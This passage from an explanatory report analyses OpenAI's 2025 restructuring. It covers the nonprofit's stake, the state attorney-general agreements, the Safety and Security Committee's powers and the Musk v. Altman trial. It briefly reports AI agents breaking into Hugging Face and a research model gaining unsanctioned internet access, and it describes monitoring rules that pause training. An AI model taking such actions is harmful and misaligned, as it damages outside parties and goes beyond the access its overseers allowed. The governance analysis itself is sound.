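| January 2025 (press reports) | $30 billion | $157 billion to $340 billion | 9% to 19% |
| 11 September 2025 | $100 billion | about $500 billion | about 20% |
| 28 October 2025 | $130 billion | about $500 billion | 26% |

The January range comes from Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which used both the last completed funding round and a higher valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking. The company's growth alone would have raised the value of a 9% to 19% share to roughly $44 billion to $96 billion by October. The remaining $34 billion to $86 billion came from a larger share. It is hard to say how much of that increase was due to the states, the campaigners or Musk.

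In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, more than three times the value of the stake it was reportedly going to receive. A charity's directors would have trouble defending a sale at $30 billion after such an offer, and petitioners asked Bonta to consider the bid when valuing the charity's assets.

OpenAI called Musk's bid a sham and said it was irrelevant to a restructuring that would not transfer control. Both objections have some merit. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, and his lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI abandoned its for-profit plans, which suggests he wanted to obstruct the plan at least as much as he wanted to buy. Much of what a buyer would have paid for was control, and the nonprofit eventually kept most of it.

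But a buyer would also have got the right to profits above the caps, which the nonprofit gave up, so the bid was at least weak evidence of what that right was worth. The $97.4 billion bid was about 29% of the company's $340 billion valuation. The Foundation ended up with 26%, a warrant and the power to appoint the board, so by that rough standard it did not do badly.

The profit caps are harder to value. Suppose the caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total. That figure is invented, since OpenAI has not disclosed the caps. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received everything above $1 trillion. Under the new one, it gets 26% of the whole amount. (The table leaves out the old 2% stake, the warrant and any later dilution.)

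| Total value for OpenAI's owners | Nonprofit's part under the old caps | Foundation's 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $30.9 trillion | $29.9 trillion | $8 trillion |

The break-even point is the total of the caps divided by 0.74. If the caps had totaled $3 trillion instead, the nonprofit would have been better off with its new stake until OpenAI was worth about $4 trillion. The $30.9 trillion in the last row is Obsolete's figure for a world with AGI, based on work by the economist Anton Korinek. The caps were originally meant to deal with that kind of world.

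The warrant would recover part of the loss. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that it could bring the Foundation hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached $5 trillion, which would narrow the gap in the third row but not close it. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for favouring speed over caution. That incentive may be weaker than it looks, because the payout depends on OpenAI's share price after 15 years, which a three-month delay in 2026 would hardly affect. Still, the warrant gives the Foundation another reason to want OpenAI to become much larger.

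*Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, proposed a different measure. It argued that OpenAI should pay at least the difference between its $500 billion valuation and what it would have been worth with the caps still in place, and that this difference might well exceed $100 billion. The idea is reasonable, but nobody can observe what OpenAI would have been worth with the caps. Its valuation had risen from $86 billion in less than two years, partly because of new products and customers.

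Public Citizen cared even more about who received the payment. It wanted the shares to go to independent charities because it regarded the nonprofit as a "rubber stamp" for the business, but the states left the shares with the Foundation.

Neither the California agreement nor Delaware's announcement gives a value for what the nonprofit gave up. Delaware at least had Moelis's advice, whereas California's agreement says the state relied on OpenAI's representation that the terms were "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit.

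### What the states can now demand

The California agreement gives the attorney general several continuing rights, and Delaware's statement has similar terms on notice, meetings and experts.

| Right | What OpenAI must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the attorney general at least 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in the Foundation's Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California | The attorney general has no vote |
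| Information | Include all material facts in the notice and answer further requests promptly | Covers only the changes that require notice |
| Meetings | Make members of a Foundation board committee available twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter or more often if needed | No duty to report a particular safety concern between meetings |
| Paid experts | Reimburse reasonable costs of reviewing a notice, including experts whom the attorney general chooses | Covers only the changes that require notice |
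| Court | Accept San Francisco Superior Court as the place for disputes | The state has to bring a case and persuade a judge |

OpenAI cannot end the agreement on its own, because termination needs both sides' written consent. Under the information rule, an incomplete notice does not count as filed, so OpenAI cannot start the 21-day period with a vague letter.

Only a few events require notice. OpenAI does not have to give notice of a model release, or of a stock-market listing unless the listing involves one of those events. OpenAI must also tell California in advance about material changes to its safety committee's authority, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period for these changes.

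In the hospital case, with a week left before release, these rights would probably have no effect, because the next quarterly meeting could be two months away and no clause obliges anyone to call the attorney general. If an employee told the office about the doubt, the office would have a route to court that ordinary members of the public lack. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the Foundation's safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, because the committee's members owe their duties to the mission.

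### If OpenAI wanted to remove its mission clause

Imagine that OpenAI is preparing to list and its bankers say that investors would pay more if the PBC deleted Article III of its certificate of incorporation, which states the mission. The change would go through these steps:

1. The PBC's board proposes the amendment.
2. The Foundation sends the attorney general a complete notice and waits at least 21 days.
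3. The Foundation's board gives or refuses its written approval.
4. The PBC's shareholders vote, as Delaware law requires for an amendment of this kind.
5. The PBC files the amendment with Delaware's secretary of state.

The Foundation can veto the change for as long as it holds its Class N stock. California's attorney general only receives notice, as does Delaware's under similar terms in Delaware's statement. The public gets no vote or notice and might first learn of the change from the filing. Much therefore depends on the Foundation's directors, most of whom also sit on the PBC's board and so would already have voted on the proposal.

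During the 21 days, Bonta could demand more information, hire experts at the Foundation's expense and tell the directors that he opposed the change. If they went ahead anyway, he would have to ask a court for an injunction.

He could base the case on the agreement itself, which says the PBC's mission "will be identical" to the nonprofit's. OpenAI would answer that the agreement also sets out a notice procedure for changing the PBC's mission, which would be pointless if no change were allowed. Both readings are plausible.

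The directors' duties are a better basis for challenging an amendment that deletes the company's mission. The agreement commits the Foundation's directors to act in support of the mission, and Delaware law already makes them answerable to the nonprofit's beneficiaries. It is hard to see how deleting the mission from the company that builds the technology would further that mission. The deletion would also undermine the mission-only rule for safety and security questions, which depends on the company having a mission. A court could block the amendment, and the attorney general could also ask the court to remove directors who had approved it.

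A rewrite would be harder to stop than a deletion. The PBC might propose to "benefit humanity by making advanced AI widely available", which sounds charitable and would make nearly any product launch look like progress. Directors could say they sincerely thought the new wording was clearer, and a judge might well defer to them.

The Foundation could also surrender its Class N stock, and would then lose its veto. The agreement leaves that decision to the Foundation's board. Surrendering the stock would presumably count as a change of control and require 21 days' notice, but here too the attorney general would have to go to court to prevent it.

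### Did the states get enough?

Critics object that receiving notice does not give the attorney general a veto, and the mission-clause case shows they are right. They also object that the attorney general depends on OpenAI for information. California's agreement says the office relied "expressly and solely" on what OpenAI had told it. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* quotes Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, part of a coalition that lobbied the states. She saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in letting the same people serve on both boards.

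The reliance clause helps the state in one way. California agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI had disclosed all material facts, so Bonta would have grounds to reopen the matter if OpenAI had hidden something important. But undoing a transaction after investors have put in more than $100 billion would be extremely disruptive, and a judge might look for a milder remedy.

The attorneys general can also compel OpenAI to provide information. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, both states opened investigations. California served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Delaware has also served one, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe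 of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Subpoenas are much stronger than quarterly meetings, but these came only after the attack. California sued in November under unfair-competition and nuisance law, according to the caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

Defenders of the settlement compare it with the December 2024 plan to end nonprofit control. Senator Chris Coons praised the settlement for keeping a nonprofit in charge while letting OpenAI compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Coons represents Delaware, which earns a lot of money from incorporating companies, so his approval is not surprising.

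Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the restructuring, still considers the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. But it calls the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, which would have ended nearly all oversight of the business by the attorneys general. Its earlier opposition makes this assessment more credible. It also suggests that the attorneys general may now supervise OpenAI more actively than before 2025. Their legal authority over the business is narrower because the nonprofit controls less of it, but they have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings where they can ask about them.

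Bonta and Jennings could have sued instead of settling, and might have saved the profit caps. They might also have lost, and a court could have narrowed their authority over OpenAI. Given that risk, settling for nonprofit control and a safety veto was defensible. Accepting only notice of a change to the mission was a weaker decision. In October 2025 OpenAI needed their cooperation within weeks to keep its funding, and they were unlikely to have as much bargaining power again. A right to withhold consent would have spared a future attorney general from having to win an injunction in 21 days.

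## OpenAI's nonprofit board and safety committee in their first year

California and Delaware can question OpenAI and go to court, but they left the vetoes to the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation's board appoints the PBC's directors and must approve certain changes to the company. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can hold back a model. In the week before the hospital model's release, only the SSC, OpenAI's management and the PBC's own board have a clear right to stop it.

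### What OpenAI's Class N stock controls

As long as the Foundation holds OpenAI's Class N stock, nobody else can appoint a director of the PBC. Under the agreement with the California Department of Justice, the PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change the article of its certificate of incorporation that states the mission
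- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other shares that can vote in the election of directors (with an exception for some Class B common stock)
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder

The list protects the Foundation's control of the company but doesn't cover the choice of chief executive, the budget, a military contract or an ordinary sale of shares to investors. Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit managed the whole business and could have intervened in any of these decisions. Now, unless the matter concerns safety or security, it has to persuade the PBC's directors or replace them.

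The agreement gives the Foundation "sole" power to appoint directors but doesn't describe its power to remove them as "sole". This is because the PBC's certificate also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, as Not For Private Gain reported in November 2025. Shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve-month period.

Investors would struggle to win such a vote. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation owns about 22% of them, investors would need roughly 86% of everyone else's shares. The Foundation could defeat them with allies who held about 11% of all shares. It will need more allies as OpenAI sells new shares, and the certificate leaves plenty of room for that by authorising more than 23 billion, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. Even if investors won, the Foundation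 would choose the new director. Still, a director who repeatedly held back profitable models would know that investors could try to remove them.

OpenAI also made its chief executive harder to dismiss. A simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. The October 2025 bylaws require two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors, according to an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Musk (reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025*, 2026). By September 2026 the PBC had eight such directors, so dismissal would take six votes. The Foundation could get around the rule by first replacing the PBC directors who objected, but that would be a much more drastic step than the 2023 vote.

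These powers can serve the people in charge as well as the mission. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly as a defence against Musk's takeover bid. If the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the business, their control of appointments will mostly strengthen them against big investors such as Microsoft.

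### Who decides what counts as a safety issue

Under the PBC's certificate, directors may consider only the mission when deciding "safety and security issues". In the hospital case, a director could not treat the company's need for revenue before its stock-market listing as a reason to vote for release. A director who voted to wait would have a good answer to shareholders who complained about the lost $2.5 billion.

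The rule still lets a director argue that revenue serves the mission because it pays for safety research and helps keep OpenAI at the front of the field. A director could vote for release on those grounds without mentioning shareholders.

A bigger weakness is that the agreement doesn't define a safety or security issue. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it reads the phrase, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). But the agreement applies the rule to everything the SSC's members do in that role, so the committee can presumably bring a question under the rule by taking it up. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said in an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025) that its remit covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues" and not only existential ones. The article's examples range from help with weapons of mass destruction to a chatbot that damages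 its users' mental health.

But the SSC can only consider concerns it hears about. If the testers' manager treated their doubt as an ordinary bug, it might never reach a director who had to apply the mission-only rule.

Other decisions involve both commercial and safety concerns, such as how much computing power to devote to testing or whether to accept a military contract. Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying, and has called on OpenAI to disclose whether the SSC reviewed its Pentagon contract. If OpenAI read the phrase too narrowly, California's attorney general could ask a court to interpret it, but the office would first have to find out which decisions the company had excluded.

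### The committee's powers

Before the recapitalization, the SSC oversaw major releases and could delay one over safety concerns, according to OpenAI's update for the February 2025 Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). The California agreement made this practice a commitment to the state and kept the committee at the Foundation instead of moving it to the PBC.

Under the agreement, the SSC reviews safety and security practices across the OpenAI group in developing and deploying models. A contract between the PBC and the Foundation gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions in this area. The SSC can also require mitigation measures, including halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

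Those thresholds come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy defining dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required for them. If the SSC had to follow the thresholds, managers could answer any objection by showing that the model had passed. The hospital model's testers suspect a problem but have no failed test, and the committee could order a three-month delay on that suspicion alone.

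It is less clear whether the SSC can stop a training run. Under the agreement, the most it can require is halting a release, but it also oversees development, and a model can do damage before release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The answer may be in the contract or in a September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, but OpenAI has published neither. The two parties to the contract also share directors, who could agree to weaken it, although the Foundation would have to notify California before any material change to the committee's authority.

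On paper, the SSC has strong rights to information. Kolter may attend every PBC board and committee meeting, and he receives the same safety information as the PBC's directors. The PBC must also give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore question the hospital model's testers and have someone repeat their work if it knew of a reason to, but the agreement doesn't require managers to pass on their doubts.

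Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for more data before a final review had delayed releases many other times, and that the company had not pushed back.

Kolter's sworn testimony is the best evidence that the committee does more than approve management's proposals. But he had an obvious interest in showing that his committee works, and Not For Private Gain notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used its authority. The committee dates from 2024, so one or both formal delays may have come before the recapitalization. A two-day delay to finish paperwork would also mean much less than a two-month delay that made the company cancel a product launch.

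### Nine directors on both boards

At the start of September 2026, the Foundation had ten directors, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. On 9 September, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as a director, and he also joined the SSC. He is a non-voting observer at the PBC, so nine of the Foundation's 11 directors now serve on both boards.

The states had required a second Foundation-only director within a year of the recapitalization, and OpenAI met the requirement about seven weeks early. California's text specifies "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), which could mean that an existing director had to give up a seat on the PBC's board. The Delaware Department of Justice summarised the same commitment as two directors who do not serve on the PBC's board. In October 2026, advocates who had opposed the restructuring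 published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which says that Christiano's appointment satisfied the requirement but was the bare minimum.

Christiano's appointment is some evidence that OpenAI did not want a compliant committee. From 2017 to 2021 he led the company's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he has warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control over AI, and thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

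The *Report Card* suggests that the appointment was a public-relations move after the Hugging Face break-in. That may explain the timing, but it doesn't make Christiano less independent. The appointment does have a drawback for the public, because Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the OpenAI Foundation announced that he will recuse himself there from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

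If the PBC's board unanimously approved a plan that the Foundation has the power to block, blocking it would take a majority of six on the Foundation's board. Kolter and Christiano would need four of the nine directors who sit on both boards to vote against a plan they had just supported. Those four would owe a different duty in the second vote, because a Foundation director answers to the mission and its beneficiaries. But they would have the same information as before, and many of the nine have business ties to OpenAI or its market.

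Shared directors have the advantage of knowing the business, and they make a damaging public fight between the two boards less likely. The agreement requires them to take annual training on their separate duties. But the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so it seems a weak safeguard against directors identifying too closely with the PBC.

The overlap is less of a problem on the SSC. The committee had four members in November 2025, so if nobody has left, it now has five, and two of them, Kolter and Christiano, serve only the Foundation. To hold back the hospital model, they would need to persuade just one other member.

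### Who does the committee's work

OpenAI has not disclosed a budget or staff for the SSC. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation worked full-time on overseeing the PBC. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March, mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026), but they work for the company the committee oversees.

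The Foundation has enough money to hire specialists for the committee. In March it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Twenty specialists at $1 million each (both hypothetical figures) would cost 2% of that, and the Foundation could also ask the PBC to lend it staff for free. The committee may have help that OpenAI hasn't announced, or its members may think they can rely on the company's own experts. Relying on them would be reasonable for routine releases but risky in the hospital case, where the committee might need someone to contradict the managers briefing it.

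At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He replied that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Although the question was about research rather than oversight, this is an odd way to describe a body that can veto the PBC's releases.

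The agreement gives the Foundation a right to reasonable resources from the PBC but sets no minimum for the SSC. The *Report Card* therefore overstates the agreement when it claims that the Foundation is required to staff the committee properly.

### The dissolved safety teams

Part-time directors depend heavily on the company's safety teams, so the way OpenAI organises those teams affects the SSC's work. The *Report Card* lists four that OpenAI has dissolved: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Its summary places all four closures after the restructuring, but its longer account spreads them over roughly two years. OpenAI closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness in 2024. Kolter testified that other teams had taken on some of the dissolved teams' research.

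The Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, which makes it the most important of the four to the SSC. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). That date is after the Hugging Face break-in, although the *Report Card* places the disbanding just before it. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and told Constantin that it has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

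The two sides agree that senior staff still cover each risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin worries that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. If so, Jain, who works for the PBC, may be the only person who can give the SSC a complete account of a model's dangers.

### Did OpenAI remove safety from its mission?

The *Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. OpenAI did drop the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, but its legal mission is the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.

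The California agreement required the mission statement in the certificate to stay the same through the recapitalization. Delaware's description of the mission still includes "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. Not For Private Gain, which has no reason to favor OpenAI, found no public change to the mission between the recapitalization and September 2026. The deletion is evidence of how OpenAI wants to present itself, but the directors' duties have not changed.

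OpenAI's charter contains a more demanding promise to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. The PBC must publish the charter and use its principles to carry out the mission, and a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this one of the state's key concessions. Not For Private Gain argues that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the PBC's certificate, which doesn't include it. OpenAI has said little about how it would decide that a project had met the charter's conditions.

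### The shelved model and the paused training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The decision is the closest real parallel to the hospital case. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had classified Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

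OpenAI has not disclosed what part, if any, the SSC played in shelving the model, and its announcement is consistent with three explanations. The committee may have ordered it. Managers may have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to block it, in which case the veto had an effect without being used. Or they may have worried about customers and lawsuits, since California and Delaware were already investigating the company.

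The decision counts against Lévesque's claim that financial interest always wins. Lévesque could reply that avoiding a scandal before a listing is also in shareholders' interest, but then almost any cautious decision would fit the claim.

OpenAI paused training at least twice. The first pause lasted two weeks and became public in August, along with new monitoring rules. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated tools should alert internal teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

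The SSC's role in these pauses is also unknown. Part-time directors could not make a decision within half an hour, so it makes sense to let staff stop a run. The committee could more usefully approve the rules in advance and decide when training may resume. A committee with a real approval right over safety should have had a say in OpenAI's decision to restart its largest training run on 28 August, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

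In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, each document would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation. The SSC's directors could then examine a written argument instead of relying on a briefing. But OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and its guidelines are preliminary.

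### How critics and OpenAI judge the first year

The *Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Its authors believe it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit, so they were unlikely to give it a good grade. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement of Christiano's appointment presents the governance structure as sound and getting stronger, but doesn't mention the SSC's staff or any model the committee had delayed.

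Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review is more informative than either because it rates 20 commitments from the restructuring separately:

| Rating | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation keeps its Class N stock; the SSC can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The SSC's contractual approval right; meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
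| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule; resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | The PBC's board committees; a second Foundation-only director; an annual public report |

Christiano's appointment has since settled one of the last three. Even these critics did not identify a commitment OpenAI had definitely broken, but they could confirm full compliance with only five. "Presumed" mostly means that they saw no sign of a breach and had no way to check.

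They doubt the mission-only rule largely because of the Hugging Face break-in and other safety incidents. Those incidents show that OpenAI's precautions failed, but not that any director put shareholders first, because careless or overworked people can make the same mistakes without thinking about the share price.

OpenAI could answer many of these questions by publishing the SSC's contract and the dates and reasons for its two formal delays. Not For Private Gain has asked for this kind of detail in the PBC's first annual report on progress towards the mission. The best evidence would be the committee's minutes from the weeks before the break-in and before the Astra decision, and an attorney general could subpoena them.

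## Private lawsuits over the mission: Musk v. Altman

Private plaintiffs can also force a company to hand over internal records, but only if a court accepts that they have the right to sue. Very few people have that right when the claim is that a charity has abandoned its purpose. Elon Musk qualified, and his suit against OpenAI, Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft went to trial in April 2026. The jury found that he had sued too late and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

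### Who may sue over a charity's purpose

California once let only its attorney general enforce a charitable trust. In 1964 the state's supreme court relaxed that rule in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, which also let trustees and others with a "special interest" in a trust sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's case in federal court in Oakland, traced this history in her January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (published by FindLaw).

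The *Holt* court thought private suits could usefully supplement the attorney general's work. It worried mainly about "harassing litigation" by the general public, and trustees posed little risk of that because they are few and already responsible for the charity.

Donors later gained a clearer right to sue. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery it had funded at the University of California, Los Angeles. The gift came with conditions, and the university had not hired anyone qualified. In 2012 a new edition of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, dropped the previous edition's bar on suits by a trust's creator. OpenAI argued that California had not adopted this change, but Gonzalez Rogers disagreed.

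| Who may sue | What they need | How Musk fared |
|---|---|---|
| Director, officer or trustee | A current position at the charity | He left OpenAI's board in 2018 |
| Donor | A gift for a specific purpose | The judge let him sue, but the jury never decided whether his gifts qualified |
| Someone else with a special interest | A stake in the trust that the general public lacks | He relied on his interest as a donor |
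| Relator | The attorney general's permission | California refused |

These rules exclude nearly everyone OpenAI is supposed to benefit, because an ordinary person has no special interest in its mission. The patients in the hospital case could not sue over that mission, and neither could a ChatGPT user or a worried AI researcher. Most donors could not either, because a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust. The restriction is sensible because a charity that anyone could sue might spend much of its money on lawyers. But it may also mean that nobody else can act if the attorney general decides not to.

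The rules are tighter still for self-dealing, meaning transactions in which a charity's directors have a financial interest. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) explains that a private plaintiff must be a current insider or a relator, and must also bring the attorney general into the case. Musk and Shivon Zilis, who sat on OpenAI's board until March 2023, sued over self-dealing. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed that claim because their past positions did not qualify them to sue.

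### The claims and the refused injunction

Musk filed the suit on 5 August 2024. By November he had expanded it to 26 claims, adding his company xAI and Zilis as plaintiffs and Microsoft and others as defendants. His central claim was that he had given money on the understanding that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source, meaning free for others to use and modify. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning the charity into a business that enriched them.

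In March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers put Musk's donations at more than $44 million, but in January 2026 she put them at about $38 million. Both sides used the lower figure at trial. It includes $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent up to September 2020.

Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from taking any step towards becoming a for-profit company until the case was over. To get one, a plaintiff generally has to show that they are likely to win, that they would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour the order.

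The case for a trust rested on emails. In June 2015, Altman sent Musk a plan for a nonprofit that would work "for the good of the world", and Musk replied "Agree on all". In September 2017, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others firmly committed to staying with the nonprofit. Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But there was no contract or gift document, and OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered making it a for-profit company.

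On 4 March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win. She called the existence of a trust a "toss-up". She favoured Musk on most other points. She agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion would cause serious and irreparable harm, and wrote that an injunction would serve the public interest if a trust existed. But she noted that Musk's own bid for OpenAI's assets weakened his claim of irreparable harm. Joe Grundfest, an emeritus law professor at Stanford, told Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, that the decision was a win for Musk despite the refusal.

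OpenAI got the time it needed to restructure before trial. The judge offered a fall 2025 trial on the core claim, but jury selection did not begin until 27 April 2026, six months after the recapitalization. By then, Musk had to ask the court to undo the restructuring rather than stop it.

This kind of suit would work poorly in the hospital case. Musk waited about three months for a judge to refuse his request, but the hospital model's testers have a week. A donor would also have to learn of the testers' doubt and convince a judge that releasing the model would break the terms of a gift.

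### Did Musk's donations create a trust?

OpenAI (2025) asked the judge in October to decide the main claims without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing and that there was no trust for him to enforce.

Musk donated much of his money to OpenAI through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at firms such as Fidelity and Vanguard. The donor gives up the money irrevocably and takes a tax deduction at once, then recommends which charities should receive it. As part of its case that Musk lacked standing to sue, OpenAI argued that he had therefore given up any legal interest in how it used the money. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in January 2026, partly because it would have made many charitable gifts much harder to enforce.

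The judge left the jury to decide whether a trust existed. According to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*, her instructions gave the example that a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease creates a trust, but a general gift to the hospital does not. Musk said he had given money specifically for safe, open-source AI that would benefit humanity and not enrich anyone. OpenAI said this described what the organisation did, so his gifts were general support.

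That question could have been decided for either side. Gonzalez Rogers had already ruled that a gift's purpose can be specific even if it matches the charity's own mission. But Musk's open-source condition looks weak because OpenAI's certificate of incorporation commits it only to "seek to" open-source its technology "when applicable".

Musk's most damaging evidence came from Brockman's private notes. In November 2017, around the time Brockman and Altman were reassuring Musk about the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because that would turn out to be a lie if they switched to a for-profit form three months later. He also wrote that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read the notes as evidence of intent to deceive. Brockman could also have been trying to work out what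 he could honestly promise. Either way, the notes are better evidence of what he wanted than of any condition attached to Musk's gifts.

### Why Musk lost

The jury heard 11 days of testimony, including hours on the board's dismissal of Altman in 2023. Three of Musk's claims remained at trial. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and Microsoft of aiding the breach.

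Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and unwind the for-profit structure. The full $150 billion would have increased the Foundation's wealth, then about $200 billion, by three-quarters. Musk's damages expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, about 3,500 times what he gave.

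The verdict form's eight questions began with the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). On 18 May the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had missed the deadline on both claims against OpenAI and its executives. The verdict was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it, but she accepted it immediately and dismissed those claims along with the one against Microsoft.

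The jury therefore never decided whether a charitable trust existed, whether OpenAI had breached it, or whether anyone had enriched themselves unjustly.

The deadlines depended on when Musk knew, or should have known, that he had a claim:

| Claim | Time limit | Date of suit | Too late if Musk knew or should have known before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 |
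| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding the breach (Microsoft) | 3 years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 |

The defendants pointed to several early warnings. Musk had testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled", and he stopped his quarterly donations that year. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment that July. In September 2020, Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". One of Microsoft's lawyers told The American Lawyer (2026) that this tweet was central to Microsoft's defence.

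Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had not told him the most important facts. Altman's 2019 message described a company whose investors "should never expect a profit". The judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the profit cap, or told him that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the new company. Musk said he discovered the breach only in 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion. His lawyer, Steven Molo, said that deal was a different matter.

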